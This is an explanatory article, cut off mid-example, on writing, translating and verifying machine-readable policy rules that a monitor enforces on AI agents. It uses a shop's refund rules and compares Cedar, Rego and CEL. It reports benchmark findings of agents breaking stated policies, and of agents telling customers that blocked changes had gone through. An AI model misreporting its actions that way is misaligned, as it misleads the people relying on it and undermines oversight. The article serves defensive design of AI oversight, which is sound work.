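# Machine-readable policy rules for AI systems: writing, checking and auditing them before deployment

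## What a machine-readable policy for an AI system is made of

A machine-readable policy is a set of rules about what a computer system may, must and must not do, written precisely enough for a program to apply. Operating systems and cloud services have used such policies for decades to decide which user may open which file. Companies now also write them for AI agents, meaning AI models that act by calling tools, such as a payment service or an email account. Each tool call is a structured request with a name and arguments, for example "issue refund, customer 4471, $180", so a program can compare it with a rule.

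Before a company lets an agent deal with its customers, somebody has to sign off that the agent will follow the company's written policy. That sign-off means little unless several conditions are met. The formal rules must match what the company wants. Together, they must never require the impossible or allow a harmful action. Every action must pass a check against the rules, and the agent must not be able to bypass it. The facts used in the check must also be correct. For example, a rule that requires a manager's approval is of little use if anybody can enter an approval.

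### Six rules for a shop

Take a shop that puts an agent on its support desk. The agent can look up orders, verify a customer's identity, issue refunds and send email. The management has written six rules for it:

- R1: The agent may refund up to $250 once it has verified the customer's identity.
- R2: The agent may refund more than $250 with a manager's approval.
- R3: If a customer reports a safety defect, the agent must refund that customer within one hour.
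- R4: Refunds to one customer may not exceed $1,000 in 30 days.
- R5: After reading payment records, the agent may not email outside addresses.
- R6: Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval.

Rules like these are common in commercial software. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "refunds above $50 require approval" and points out that either an attack or an honest mistake can break such a rule. The same wording covers both cases, so management does not have to decide in advance which one it is guarding against.

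### The parts of a rule

A policy rule allows, forbids or requires an action under given conditions. A machine-readable rule has up to five parts: the actor, the action, the condition, the effect and the exception. Ordinary English often leaves some of these out. R6, for example, never mentions its actor, the agent. Its action is issuing a refund, and its condition is that the amount exceeds $500. Its effect is a prohibition, though "need" sounds milder, and its exception is a manager's approval. The full rule is that the agent may not issue a refund above $500 unless a manager has approved it.

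Policy languages, the small formal languages people use to write such rules, divide a rule into slightly different parts. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a rule in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services, as having an effect, a principal (the actor), an action, a resource (the thing acted on) and optional "when" and "unless" conditions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) splits a rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its example, the trigger is an agent being about to transfer money, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family, and the enforcement is to stop and get the user's confirmation.

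A rule's effect can be a permission (R1 and R2), a prohibition (R4, R5 and R6) or an obligation (R3). The system can check permissions and prohibitions as soon as a tool call arrives. But the agent breaks R3 by not paying a refund, which leaves no call to check. A program that can only allow or block calls cannot make the agent pay, so another part of the system has to check that the refund is paid on time. Many policy languages leave out obligations.

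A policy with several rules also needs conventions for combining them. The usual starting point is default deny, which means the system blocks any action that no rule allows. If the shop later connects a tool for issuing store credit, the agent cannot use it until somebody writes a rule that permits it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) called this principle "fail-safe defaults" and advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Default deny makes omissions easier to notice, because a forgotten permission leads to a customer complaint, while a forgotten prohibition in a system that allows everything by default causes a loss that may go unnoticed.

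The other common convention is that a prohibition overrides a permission. Suppose a customer has received $900 in refunds this month and now wants another $200. R1 permits the refund but R4 forbids it, so the refund is not issued. The order of the rules makes no difference, and adding a prohibition can never allow an action that was blocked before. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of this sort for its own policy language, using the proof checker Lean. It is less strict about defaults, and its main example allows any action that matches no rule. That is easier to defend for *Tether*'s agents, which work at a command line where nobody could list every harmless command, than for a shop's agent with four tools.

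### Rules that depend on the past

A rule is stateless if the current request alone is enough to decide it. R6 is stateless, provided the refund request includes the amount and the approval. The result of a stateful rule also depends on what happened earlier. R5 is stateful because it allows an email to an outside address at nine o'clock but forbids an identical one at ten if the agent has read payment records in between. R4 is also stateful because it needs a running total over 30 days. R1 is stateless if the shop's software marks each request "identity verified", but stateful if the checking program has to keep its own record of the identity check.

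Sistla and colleagues describe an agent that uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. The policy should allow the first upload and deny the second, but a rule based on the command alone cannot do both. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has an example close to R5, in which an action becomes forbidden once the agent has read a finance document in the same session.

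Designers have tried different notations for rules that depend on earlier actions. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes whole sequences of tool calls, and a new call is allowed only if adding it to the history so far still gives the beginning of an allowed sequence. AWS's *Temporal policies* keeps the permit-and-forbid form and adds conditions on the past. Its sample rule permits a sale of shares only if a matching approval came through within the previous hour. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS wrote a separate language for such rules, Dogwood, because conditions on history do not support the automated analysis available for Cedar. Stateful rules are therefore harder to check for anyone who has to sign off a policy, but some of the harms most worth catching require them.

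### The monitor

Written rules need a program, called the monitor, to enforce them. The monitor runs outside the model, checks each tool call against the rules before the call reaches the tool, and either passes it on or blocks it.

The idea goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. The authorisations form a table with users and programs as rows and the things they might reach as columns. Each cell lists the privileges that apply, such as read, write or execute. Anderson required any implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study.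 Volume 2* (1972) states the size requirement more bluntly, saying that it must be possible to prove the mechanism correct.

The study then compared Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, with these requirements. GCOS III ran mostly with its memory checks suspended, so the check did not always happen. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Attackers had broken into it repeatedly. Anderson was also sceptical of the "tiger teams" that the government paid to attack its own systems, because an attack can reveal a flaw, but the system's security remains unknown if the attack fails. Testing an agent with sample conversations has the same limitation. A long run without a breach suggests an upper limit on how often breaches happen under similar conditions, but it cannot show that they never will.

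The main reason to separate the monitor from the model is to keep the monitor small. Nobody can analyse a large language model completely, but a program that checks a refund against six rules can be short enough to prove correct. Sistla and colleagues therefore treat the model as untrusted. They assume that an adversary has read the policy and can make the model issue any command, but cannot alter or bypass the monitor.

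Anderson listed what the reference monitor leaves out, including user authentication, physical security and the protection of communications. The shop's monitor has the same limits. It can hold back a $400 refund until the system records a manager's approval. But if a colleague enters that approval on the manager's unlocked computer, the monitor will work correctly and still release a refund the manager never approved.

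### From access tables to policy as code

Anderson's table suits a system with a fixed list of users and files. It works poorly for a rule such as R1, which depends on an amount. People developed access-control languages to express such conditions. XACML, a 2003 standard, wrote them in XML, a verbose markup format. From 2016, the open-source Open Policy Agent and its language, Rego, helped spread policy as code, in which a team keeps its rules in text files and reviews, tests and versions them like other software. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) stresses separating access rules from application code, so that a team can change a rule without rewriting the application. AgentSpec and Dogwood apply the same approach to AI agents.

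### Why not just tell the model?

The easier alternative is to put the six rules into the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before every conversation, or to train the model until it follows them. Both methods change how likely the model is to attempt a forbidden refund, but neither blocks an attempt from reaching the payment service. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prompt is also vulnerable to attack because it relies on the same model to interpret untrusted text and to enforce the limits, so a message that misleads the model can also stop it from enforcing them.

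They also tested four models on simulated business systems, first without any rules about handling data, then with six such rules in the prompt, and then with the same prompt and a monitor. Forbidden changes went through in 8.1% of runs without the rules, 5.5% with the rules in the prompt, and none with the monitor added. The prompt had a larger effect on the models' answers, reducing the share that revealed a protected value word for word from 27.5% to 3.7%. The test set concentrates on cases where a policy should intervene, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic.

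Hong and colleagues studied rules that the prompt stated and that simple code could have enforced. Without such code, models broke at least one of these rules in 20% to 78% of runs. The highest rate came from medical-record tasks in which the simulated user tried to provoke a breach. On airline tasks, the rate fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with the newer GPT-5, so better models clearly help, though both of these are now old.

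Evidence on the newest models is harder to interpret. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found some kind of violation in 40% of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. Even the four best models had violations in 22% to 24% of their runs. Only 13 runs involved an action that a stated policy forbade, and nearly all of those were attempts at one prohibited deletion of records. But most of the tasks gave the model no safety rules to break, so the low count is little reassurance. The benchmark also shows that monitoring an agent's tool calls leaves much of what it tells people unchecked. A gateway blocked every change the models attempted, and in most of the tasks it notified them, but they often assured the customer or a colleague that the change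 had gone through.

Training can be very effective within the range of cases it covers. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The tasks included refunds above an approval limit, though the prompt did not spell out the restriction. After a model had correctly released an item, such as a file whose legal hold had ended, it became more likely to release the next similar item even though that item was still restricted. In the worst case, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. Additional training brought that share back to nearly 100% in every model that received it. However, this result covers only the situations tested, and nobody had described this weakness before the study. A monitor applying R2 does not have this weakness, because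 it checks each refund independently of earlier approvals.

Blocking can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) gave models an airline's policy in the prompt. GPT 5.4 completed 46% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72%. Adding checks in ordinary code raised GPT 5.4 to 52% but lowered Sonnet to 58%, because the checks also stopped legitimate bookings and changes. Hong and colleagues found no such loss; their agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without. The results probably differ because the checks in Kang's comparison received only the arguments of each call, while about two thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the customer has said yes. Hong and colleagues judged 74% of the requirements they examined to be enforceable by code. The rest,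 which included rules about tone and common sense, still depend on the model or on another model's judgement.

### What a solver does

Another advantage of formal rules over a prompt is that a program can check them before the agent handles any customers. A solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Suppose *a* is the amount of a refund in dollars, *v* is whether the agent has verified the customer's identity, and a programmer encodes R1 as "allow if *a* ≤ 250 and *v*". To check whether this rule could ever allow a refund to an unverified customer, we give the solver the formula "*a* ≤ 250 and *v* and not *v*". It proves that no values satisfy the formula, which rules out such a refund for every amount, including those no tester would have tried. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the formula would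 be "(*a* ≤ 250 or *v*) and not *v*", and the solver would return *a* = 100, *v* = false. This is a counterexample, a specific case in which the desired property fails, here a $100 refund to an unverified customer. Solvers handle simple comparisons like these easily, but some formulas are too hard, and the query then ends undecided. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial use of this kind of automated reasoning, which flags draft rules that are too permissive or too restrictive, or whose conditions can never hold. The solver checks only the formula, so if management meant $200 and the programmer wrote 250, it will find nothing wrong.

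## Turning a written policy into precise rules

A mistake in translating the company's documents into formal rules carries through to every later check. The drafter, who writes the formal rules, therefore starts by collecting everything that contains part of the policy. The drafter then splits it into statements that each allow, forbid or require one thing, and names the events and facts on which those statements depend. The drafter also gives vague words fixed definitions and records exceptions. The policy's owner, who at the shop is the head of customer support, then approves each rule.

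### Collecting and splitting the documents

Companies rarely keep a refund policy in one place. The shop has a handbook for support staff, terms of sale for customers, a limit in the payment software and perhaps an email from last December about late returns of Christmas presents. Some of the policy may be unwritten. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson points out that at many companies, the rules are known only to a few veteran employees or lie in exceptions that nobody recorded. The drafter therefore also has to interview people and ask which refunds they make or refuse despite the handbook.

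*AutoCedar*, which translates English requirements into Cedar, splits a document mechanically at headings, blank lines and the ends of sentences. It gives each sentence a tag made from its headings, position and line number, and everything later derived from the sentence cites this tag. So a reader can trace a rule back to its source, and a correction to one sentence reopens only the rules that depend on it.

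A single sentence can still contain two rules or change the meaning of another sentence. *AutoCedar* uses the running example of a musician's policy for sharing an album. Band members may download any track, the producer "may also" download any track, and nobody may download a track under embargo. The sentence about the producer could allow a second group to download, or it could require a band member to be the producer as well, though the word "also" favours the first reading. The embargo restricts everyone. *AutoCedar* records these decisions in a map of alternatives and restrictions, which a reviewer approves before any formal policy is written. If the document doesn't make clear whether it lists every way to get permission for an action, the system also asks the reviewer.

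For refunds, the shop answers that R1 and R2 are the only permissions. Asking the same question about other actions shows that none of the six rules permits the agent to look up an order, verify an identity or send an email, although management plainly expects it to do all three. Under default deny, the monitor would block these actions, so the drafter adds three unconditional permissions for these tools and has the owner approve them along with the other rules.

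### Naming events and facts

The people who know what a policy should achieve are often not programmers. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for lawyers, ethicists and others who set requirements for machines such as care robots. They name events, which happen at a particular moment, and measures, which are values the system can read, such as whether a patient is stressed. They then write rules of the form "when this event happens, respond like this" in a small language called SLEEC.

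Their opening example starts from the principle that care services should protect people's privacy and autonomy, which no program can check. The concrete rule is that a robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. A program can apply that rule if the robot can recognise the request and tell whether the user is dressed. The rule covers far less than the principle, so one principle may need many such rules.

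For the shop, the events are a message from a customer, a look-up that returns payment details, a refund request and an email request. The facts are the amount, the customer's identity, any approval, the total refunded so far and the recipient's address. The drafter also records which system supplies each fact. The agent's statement that it has verified a customer is a poor source, because a misleading message could cause the agent to say so falsely.

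Names also leave out knowledge that people take for granted. Feng and colleagues give two rules for a device with a low battery: one mutes notifications, and the other sends the user a warning. A person sees the clash, but a solver treats the two names as unrelated symbols and finds no conflict. The researchers had a language model suggest relations between names, for example that two events cannot happen together or that one always comes before the other. A program then removed suggestions that contradicted each other, and the people setting the requirements reviewed the rest. The shop needs one such relation for R5, namely that every customer's email address is an outside address.

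### Defining the vague words

Many people who write rules for agents skip this step. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no rules. Another 24% gave only broad goals with the key word undefined, such as an instruction to refuse "anything unsafe". In one benchmark for sales software, no single rule fits two of the tasks. The agent was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer was "qualified" in one task, but to answer an almost identical question in the other.

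R1 depends on the word "verified". The owner decides that a customer counts as verified after entering a one-time code, which the identity service sends to the phone number or email address on the account. A name and an order number would be a weak test, since both may be printed on the parcel. Verification lasts 30 minutes or until the conversation ends, whichever comes first. A longer period would save customers from entering a second code, but would give more time to anyone who gets hold of an open chat window.

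The verification must also be tied to a particular account. If the shop's software recorded only that "this conversation is verified", a customer could enter a code for their own account and then ask for a refund on somebody else's. *AutoCedar* gives a similar example, in which the schema (the list of types and attributes that rules may use) has to connect an album to its own band. If the schema gives each user only a role called "band member", a member of any band can download the album. No later check can detect that mistake, because every later check uses the same schema.

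A manager's approval is an entry in the shop's approval system by an employee with the manager role, and it covers one refund of a stated amount to a stated customer. The 30 days in R4 are the 30 days before the request, not a calendar month. A customer who receives $600 on 31 January therefore cannot receive another $600 on 1 February, even if a manager approved both refunds. Counting by calendar month would allow the second one. R4 does not specify who issues the refunds, so those issued by human staff also count towards the total.

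In R5, the agent has "read payment records" once an order look-up returns card or bank details. "After" means for the rest of that conversation, and an outside address is any address not on the company's domain. Taken literally, the rule stops the agent from emailing a customer a summary of the conversation once it has seen their card details. The owner accepts that because the order system sends receipts automatically.

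"Safety defect" is harder to define precisely. A charger that melted surely has one, but it is unclear whether a lamp that "gets quite warm" does. R3 could use a list of words such as "fire", "shock" and "burn", but this would miss a customer who writes that the charger "went soft and smelled funny". Hong and colleagues discuss a similar rewording of a rule against offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it". The reworded rule would block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but it would turn away most people who ask for compensation.

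The shop instead uses a model separate from the agent to label each incoming message as a safety report or not, and staff review a sample of the labels. The formal rule refers only to the label. A solver can derive what the rules require when a message is labeled a safety report, but it cannot check whether the label is correct. The original wording also left open when the hour in R3 starts and how much is refunded. The hour now starts when the message arrives, and the refund is the price the customer paid for the item.

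Some instructions should stay out of the formal policy. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in CBINEWS, contrasts a refund limit, which finance can set, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers, which a person has to interpret. The shop can keep that kind of instruction in the agent's prompt, as long as nobody counts it among the rules the monitor enforces.

To identify exceptions, the drafter asks the owner who can waive each rule. A manager can lift the prohibition in R6. The owner says nobody can waive R4, and R5 has no exception either. A drafter who doesn't ask might easily assume that a manager's approval overrides every limit on refunds.

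### Drafting with a language model

Language models can now do much of this drafting. The prompt usually contains the policy text and a schema of the tools, with the name and type of each argument. *RAISE* (2026), for example, gives the model a Cedar schema and one requirement in English, and instructs it to write policies that implement exactly that requirement. A validator then checks the draft against the schema and rejects it if, for instance, it refers to "refund_total" when the refund tool's argument is called "amount". A solver can look for other faults, such as a condition that no request could meet. Finally, a program or another model translates the rule back into English so that a reviewer can compare it with the original sentence.

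AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, can generate candidate Cedar rules from a description in English. It validates the rules against the tool schema and then runs automated reasoning checks on them. AWS's documentation gives no figure for how often the rules match what the author meant, and the checks cannot determine this because they analyze only the formal rules.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system from the company Sondera that drafts Cedar rules from an agent's prompt, its tool descriptions and company policy documents. Cedar's tools check the syntax, the schema and contradictions, while a second model acts as a critic and judges whether the rules reflect the original text. They tested the system on an 88-rule policy for an assistant that works with medical records, by replaying recorded runs of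 the agent against the generated rules.

The rules blocked almost every run in which the agent tried to change a record. On the ordinary, harmless tasks, they stopped 89 of 89 such runs in one setting, 79 of 84 in another and 85 of 86 in a third. Mondl and colleagues take these high rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than earlier handwritten checks did. That may be true, since the policy requires confirmation before every change and the recorded agents may never have asked for it. But the block rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because a faulty translation of the policy that blocked every change would produce rates just as high.

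*AutoCedar* gets closer to testing meaning because it fixes a target before the model writes the policy. A model turns each requirement into a small condition, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves each condition alongside its source sentence. The system uses these conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. For R1 on its own, the target would require the policy to allow a $180 refund to a verified customer. The model then writes the whole policy, and a solver compares it with the target. If the comparison fails, the model receives a counterexample and a direction to tighten or loosen the policy. On 100 benchmark tasks, GPT-5.5 met the target in 94 with the solver's plain output and in all 100 with these directions added.

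### How accurate the translations are

*AutoCedar* measures accuracy on 200 cases, each with a correct policy to compare against. For each case, an ordinary program compiled a structured specification into a correct Cedar policy, and a language model reworded the specification as an English requirement. GPT-6-Luna then received the English requirement and the schema. When it wrote the policy directly, the result allowed exactly the same requests as the correct policy in 132 cases (66%). With *AutoCedar*'s approved conditions and solver checks, the same model succeeded in 178 cases (89%).

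Three of the remaining runs did not finish. The other 19 each produced a policy that passed every check but was wrong because the approved target was wrong. In 16 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow requests it should have denied, which is the more dangerous error for a shop that hands out money. The English in this test was clearer than most company documents because a model had written it from a complete specification. The evaluation did not measure how well people review, so it cannot show how many of the 19 errors a careful owner would have caught.

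*AutoCedar* also tests policies generated from real requirements documents for a health-record system, a university's course registration and a conference, where the model had to write the schema as well. The test used 316 requests, with correct outcomes derived from another team's annotations. *AutoCedar*'s schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the schemas could express 253, but the policies decided only 109 correctly. Most of the failures came from the health-record system, where the model had used resources and actions too general to capture the distinctions the rules relied on.

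*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports a higher figure on similar documents. For each sentence, the model, Qwen3.8-27B, fills in a fixed template that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program turns the template into a policy. Of 714 sentences, 95.7% came out faithful to the original, meaning that the main permission or duty was right, though a name might be too broad or a small detail missing. The share with no problems was 77%. The researchers marked the results themselves with help from a language model, but without knowing which system had produced each one.

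This gap between 77% and 95.7% matters for a refund policy because a rule can depend on a small detail. Of the 31 sentences that Habib and colleagues marked as errors, 18 recorded a permission or duty only as a statement about what belongs to what, seven gave a duty the wrong trigger and four dropped a condition. Without its condition, R1 would let the agent refund anyone up to $250. Their template also cannot express quantities, so it could not record the amounts in R1, R2, R4 and R6. Neither study therefore gives an error rate that the shop could adopt for its own policy, but with only six rules, the owner can check every one.

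### Platzer's objection and the replies to it

*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) describes Greenlight as a service that turns plain-language rules into enforced ones and looks for gaps and conflicts in them. In December 2026, the computer scientist André Platzer objected in *IEEE Spectrum* that users of Greenlight can never be certain the translation from English into logic is correct. He is right about certainty. A solver can prove that two formulas mean the same, but an English sentence is not a formula, and often its author never decided what it should mean in every case. In practice, what matters is how many errors a company can find before it relies on the rules.

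Back-translation is the best-measured check. In Habib and colleagues' method, a program turns each rule into an English sentence using a fixed template, and a model judges whether the source sentence states that rule. Together with a few simple automatic checks, this flagged 75 of the 714 sentences for human review, and these contained 26 of the 31 errors. The researchers also planted errors in correct policies, for instance by giving access to a patient's whole record where the sentence mentioned only an identifier. Back-translation found 91% of errors of that kind, while tests of the policy's structure found 9%.

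In three of the five real errors it missed, the rule had lost a condition. It probably missed them because a rule without its condition still resembles the source. "The agent may refund up to $250" looks like something in R1, and a reader has to notice that the condition is missing. The shop's reviewer should therefore also check that every phrase of the original has a counterpart in the rule.

Another reply is to have two translators work independently and compare the results with a solver. Suppose one translator writes R1 as "*a* ≤ 250 and *v*", with *a* for the amount and *v* for a verified customer, and the other writes "*a* < 250 and *v*". The solver finds values that make one formula true and the other false, here *a* = 250 and *v* = true. The owner then only has to answer whether the agent may refund a verified customer exactly $250, and doesn't need to read either formula.

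*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a related method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, back into English and then into logic again, and a solver compared the two formulas. Where they differed, a model tried to identify the faulty step and repair it. A separate language model compared the original English with the back-translation to measure how much the meaning had changed. The change was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large in rules that still failed the solver's comparison after repair as in rules that passed.

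Agreement between the two formulas is weaker evidence here than agreement between independent translators would be. If the first translation of R1 has $200 instead of $250, the back-translation will read "up to $200", the second formula will also have 200, and the solver will find no difference. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that both formulas can agree and still be wrong. Two drafters who each start from the original sentence would expose this slip, but they could still share a misreading. When Habib and colleagues repeated their back-translation check with a judge from another model family, it missed seven of the 31 errors, while the first judge had missed five. Both judges missed the same four errors, so adding the second caught only one more.

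Reviewing examples helps with misreadings that both translators share, because the owner judges outcomes instead of wording. The most useful examples lie at the edges of a rule, such as refunds of $250.00 and $250.01, or a verification that is 29 or 31 minutes old. There is little evidence on how well people do this. For *AutoCedar*, 14 participants compared pairs of policy excerpts on specific requests, and in 82 of 98 answers they preferred *AutoCedar*'s version to the directly generated one. This shows people can tell a better policy from a worse one when they see both, but an owner usually sees only one.

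These replies make an undetected error less likely but don't rule it out, so Platzer's objection still applies to any claim about the original English policy. A company can avoid part of the problem by having the policy's owner approve the formal readings, with their definitions and examples, as the official policy. If the handbook and the approved reading later differ, the company knows which one the monitor enforces and who has to resolve the difference.

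### The approved readings

The drafter encodes R1 and R2 literally, as two separate permissions. Each applies to a single refund request, regardless of any earlier ones. R2 does not mention identity, so its formal version doesn't either. If the drafter suspects that management wanted more than this, adding it without telling anyone would replace the owner's policy with the drafter's guess, and nobody would know that there had been a question to answer.

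R3 creates a duty but not a permission, so a refund that R3 requires must still satisfy R1 or R2 and must not break R4 or R6. The three added permissions for look-ups, identity checks and emails apply throughout. Any action that no rule permits is denied, and a prohibition overrides a permission.

| Rule | Effect | Formal reading | Facts and their source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Permission | Allow a refund if *a* ≤ 250 and *v* | *a*: amount in dollars, from the refund request. *v*: the identity service confirmed a code for this customer in this conversation, at most 30 minutes ago |
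| R2 | Permission | Allow a refund if *a* > 250 and *m* | *m*: the approval system holds a manager's unused approval for this customer and amount |
| R3 | Obligation | When *s* happens, refund *p* to that customer within 60 minutes | *s*: arrival of a message that the labelling model marks as a safety report. *p*: price paid for the item, from the order records |
| R4 | Prohibition | Forbid a refund if *t* + *a* > 1,000 | *t*: total refunded to this customer in the previous 30 days, by the agent or by staff, from the payment service |
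| R5 | Prohibition | Forbid an email if *r* and *o* | *r*: an order look-up returned card or bank details earlier in this conversation. *o*: the recipient's address is outside the company's domain |
| R6 | Prohibition | Forbid a refund if *a* > 500 and not *m* | *a* and *m* as above |

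## Writing rules about a single action

The monitor cannot run a table of approved readings, so the drafter must then write the rules in a policy language. Two kinds of policy language are common for rules about a single proposed action. In an authorisation language, each tool call is a request that the rules either allow or deny. In a trigger-check-respond language, an event triggers a rule, which tests some conditions and then carries out a response, such as asking a person to confirm.

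### Permit and forbid in Cedar

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design of the authorisation language Cedar. Each request has a principal, an action, a resource and a context, which is a record of further facts such as the time. A rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that limits the principals, actions and resources it covers, and any "when" or "unless" conditions.

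In the shop's case, the principal is the agent, the action is issuing a refund and the resource is the customer's account. R1 and R2 then look like this:

```
// R1
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource is CustomerAccount
)
when { context.input.cents <= 25000 && context.verified };

// R2
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
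  resource is CustomerAccount
)
when { context.input.cents > 25000 && context.approved };
```

The sign "&&" means "and". The amounts are in cents because Cedar's basic number type holds only whole numbers, and the shop has to tell $250.00 from $250.01.

The word "input" marks what the agent wrote in its tool call. The other two facts come from the shop's software. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction in a bulk-discount rule, where the model supplies the order quantity but the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot change. If the drafter wrote "context.input.verified" in R1 by mistake, the rule would rely on the agent's claim to have verified the customer.

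Suppose a verified customer with no earlier refunds asks for $200. R1 applies because the customer is verified and the amount, 20,000 cents, is at most 25,000. R2 doesn't apply because the amount is too small. The two prohibitions on refunds, R4 and R6, don't apply either, so Cedar returns "allow".

Suppose the same customer asks for $300 instead, and no manager has approved it. R1 doesn't apply because of the amount, and R2 doesn't apply because the approval is missing. R6 applies only above $500, so no rule prohibits the request, but no rule permits it either, and Cedar returns "deny". Cedar also reports which rules determined its decision, but here that list is empty, so the shop's software has to work out that a manager's approval would have changed the result.

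Cedar allows a request exactly when at least one permit rule applies to it and no forbid rule does. The order in which the engine evaluates the rules cannot affect the decision, because evaluating one rule never changes the data that another rule reads.

A missing fact can cause more trouble than the order of the rules. If a rule fails with an error, Cedar skips it. Skipping R1 or R2 at worst blocks a legitimate refund, but skipping R4 because the 30-day total is missing would lift the $1,000 limit. If the schema marks the total as optional, Cedar's validator rejects a rule that reads the total without first checking that it exists. But even with that check, R4 would have no effect when the total is missing. The drafter should make the total a required fact and have the monitor refuse any request without it.

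### What Cedar leaves out

Cutler and colleagues wanted a language that was expressive, fast, safe and open to analysis, but they point out that expressiveness conflicts with the other three aims. Cedar therefore has no general loops, and its rules cannot change data or remember earlier requests. Without loops, a rule for R4 could not add up the customer's refunds even if the shop's software gave Cedar a list of them, so the software has to supply the total.

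In return, a program can translate Cedar rules exactly into formulas for a solver. For the rules of three sample applications, translating the rules and answering a question about them took 75 milliseconds on average. Simple rules also run quickly. On random inputs for the same applications, Cedar decided requests about 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. Most of the researchers worked at AWS, which created Cedar. The speed difference matters more for a busy web service than for an agent that takes seconds to compose each tool call.

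### Rego and CEL

Rego builds on Datalog, a logic language for querying data. It can express more than Cedar, and a Rego version of R4 could add up the customer's refunds itself. However, the drafter must write out conventions that are built into Cedar. Microsoft's sample Rego policy for agents contains the line "default allow = false", and a drafter who wants prohibitions to override permissions must write that into the policy too. Rego is also harder to analyse. For example, a Rego rule can send a web request and use the reply, which is not available to any solver in advance.

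Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is smaller than either. It expresses single conditions, and the system around it has to supply the effects and the convention for combining rules. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, uses CEL for checks such as "object.spec.replicas <= 5", which limits a program to five copies. By design, CEL cannot express every possible computation. Google's *Common Expression Language* explains that CEL cannot change data and that the time to evaluate an expression grows only in proportion to its size.

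A CEL condition can evaluate to true, false, error or unknown. R2's condition is "the amount is above $250 and a manager has approved". If nobody has looked up the approval yet, the condition is false for a $180 refund, whether or not a manager has approved it. For a $300 refund it is unknown, and the result identifies the missing fact. The shop could therefore look up approvals only for refunds above $250. Cedar can also evaluate rules on partial information. When an agent requests its list of tools, AgentCore leaves out those that the rules would block regardless of the arguments, so the model doesn't see them.

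Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) recommends running proposed rules on past or invented data as an alternative to formal verification, though a verifier for CEL now exists. It argues, as Platzer does, that the translation from natural language into logic is uncertain. But replaying last year's refunds tests the same translation and, like the owner's review of examples, can expose a misreading. It cannot reveal a mistake that affects only refunds nobody has requested yet.

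### Why OpenShell chose Cedar

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor program checks each outbound request and can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. Red Hat describes an OpenShell set-up in which Open Policy Agent enforces the network rules. In November 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced the move to Cedar and gave three reasons: decidable comparison of policies, an open industry standard and a path to rules about time.

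Comparing two versions of a policy means finding out whether one allows a request that the other denies. AWS gives an example in which reading the rules is not enough. A rule allowed discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless they included limited-edition products. Somebody then changed the exception to apply only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter, but it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked. Such a comparison is decidable if a procedure exists that always reaches the right answer, though a solver may still run out of time on a large policy. In OpenShell, an operator can use the comparison to check whether a change gives an agent any new access before approving it.

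The other two reasons are weaker grounds for preferring Cedar to Rego. Cedar has joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects. But as InfoQ (2026) notes, Open Policy Agent also belongs to the foundation and has already reached "graduated" status, its highest maturity level. Cedar needs an addition, such as Dogwood, to express rules about time.

### Rules that choose a response

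Cedar's work ends once it has denied the unapproved $300 refund. In AgentSpec, the next step is part of the rule:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check
  amount_over_250
  !manager_approved
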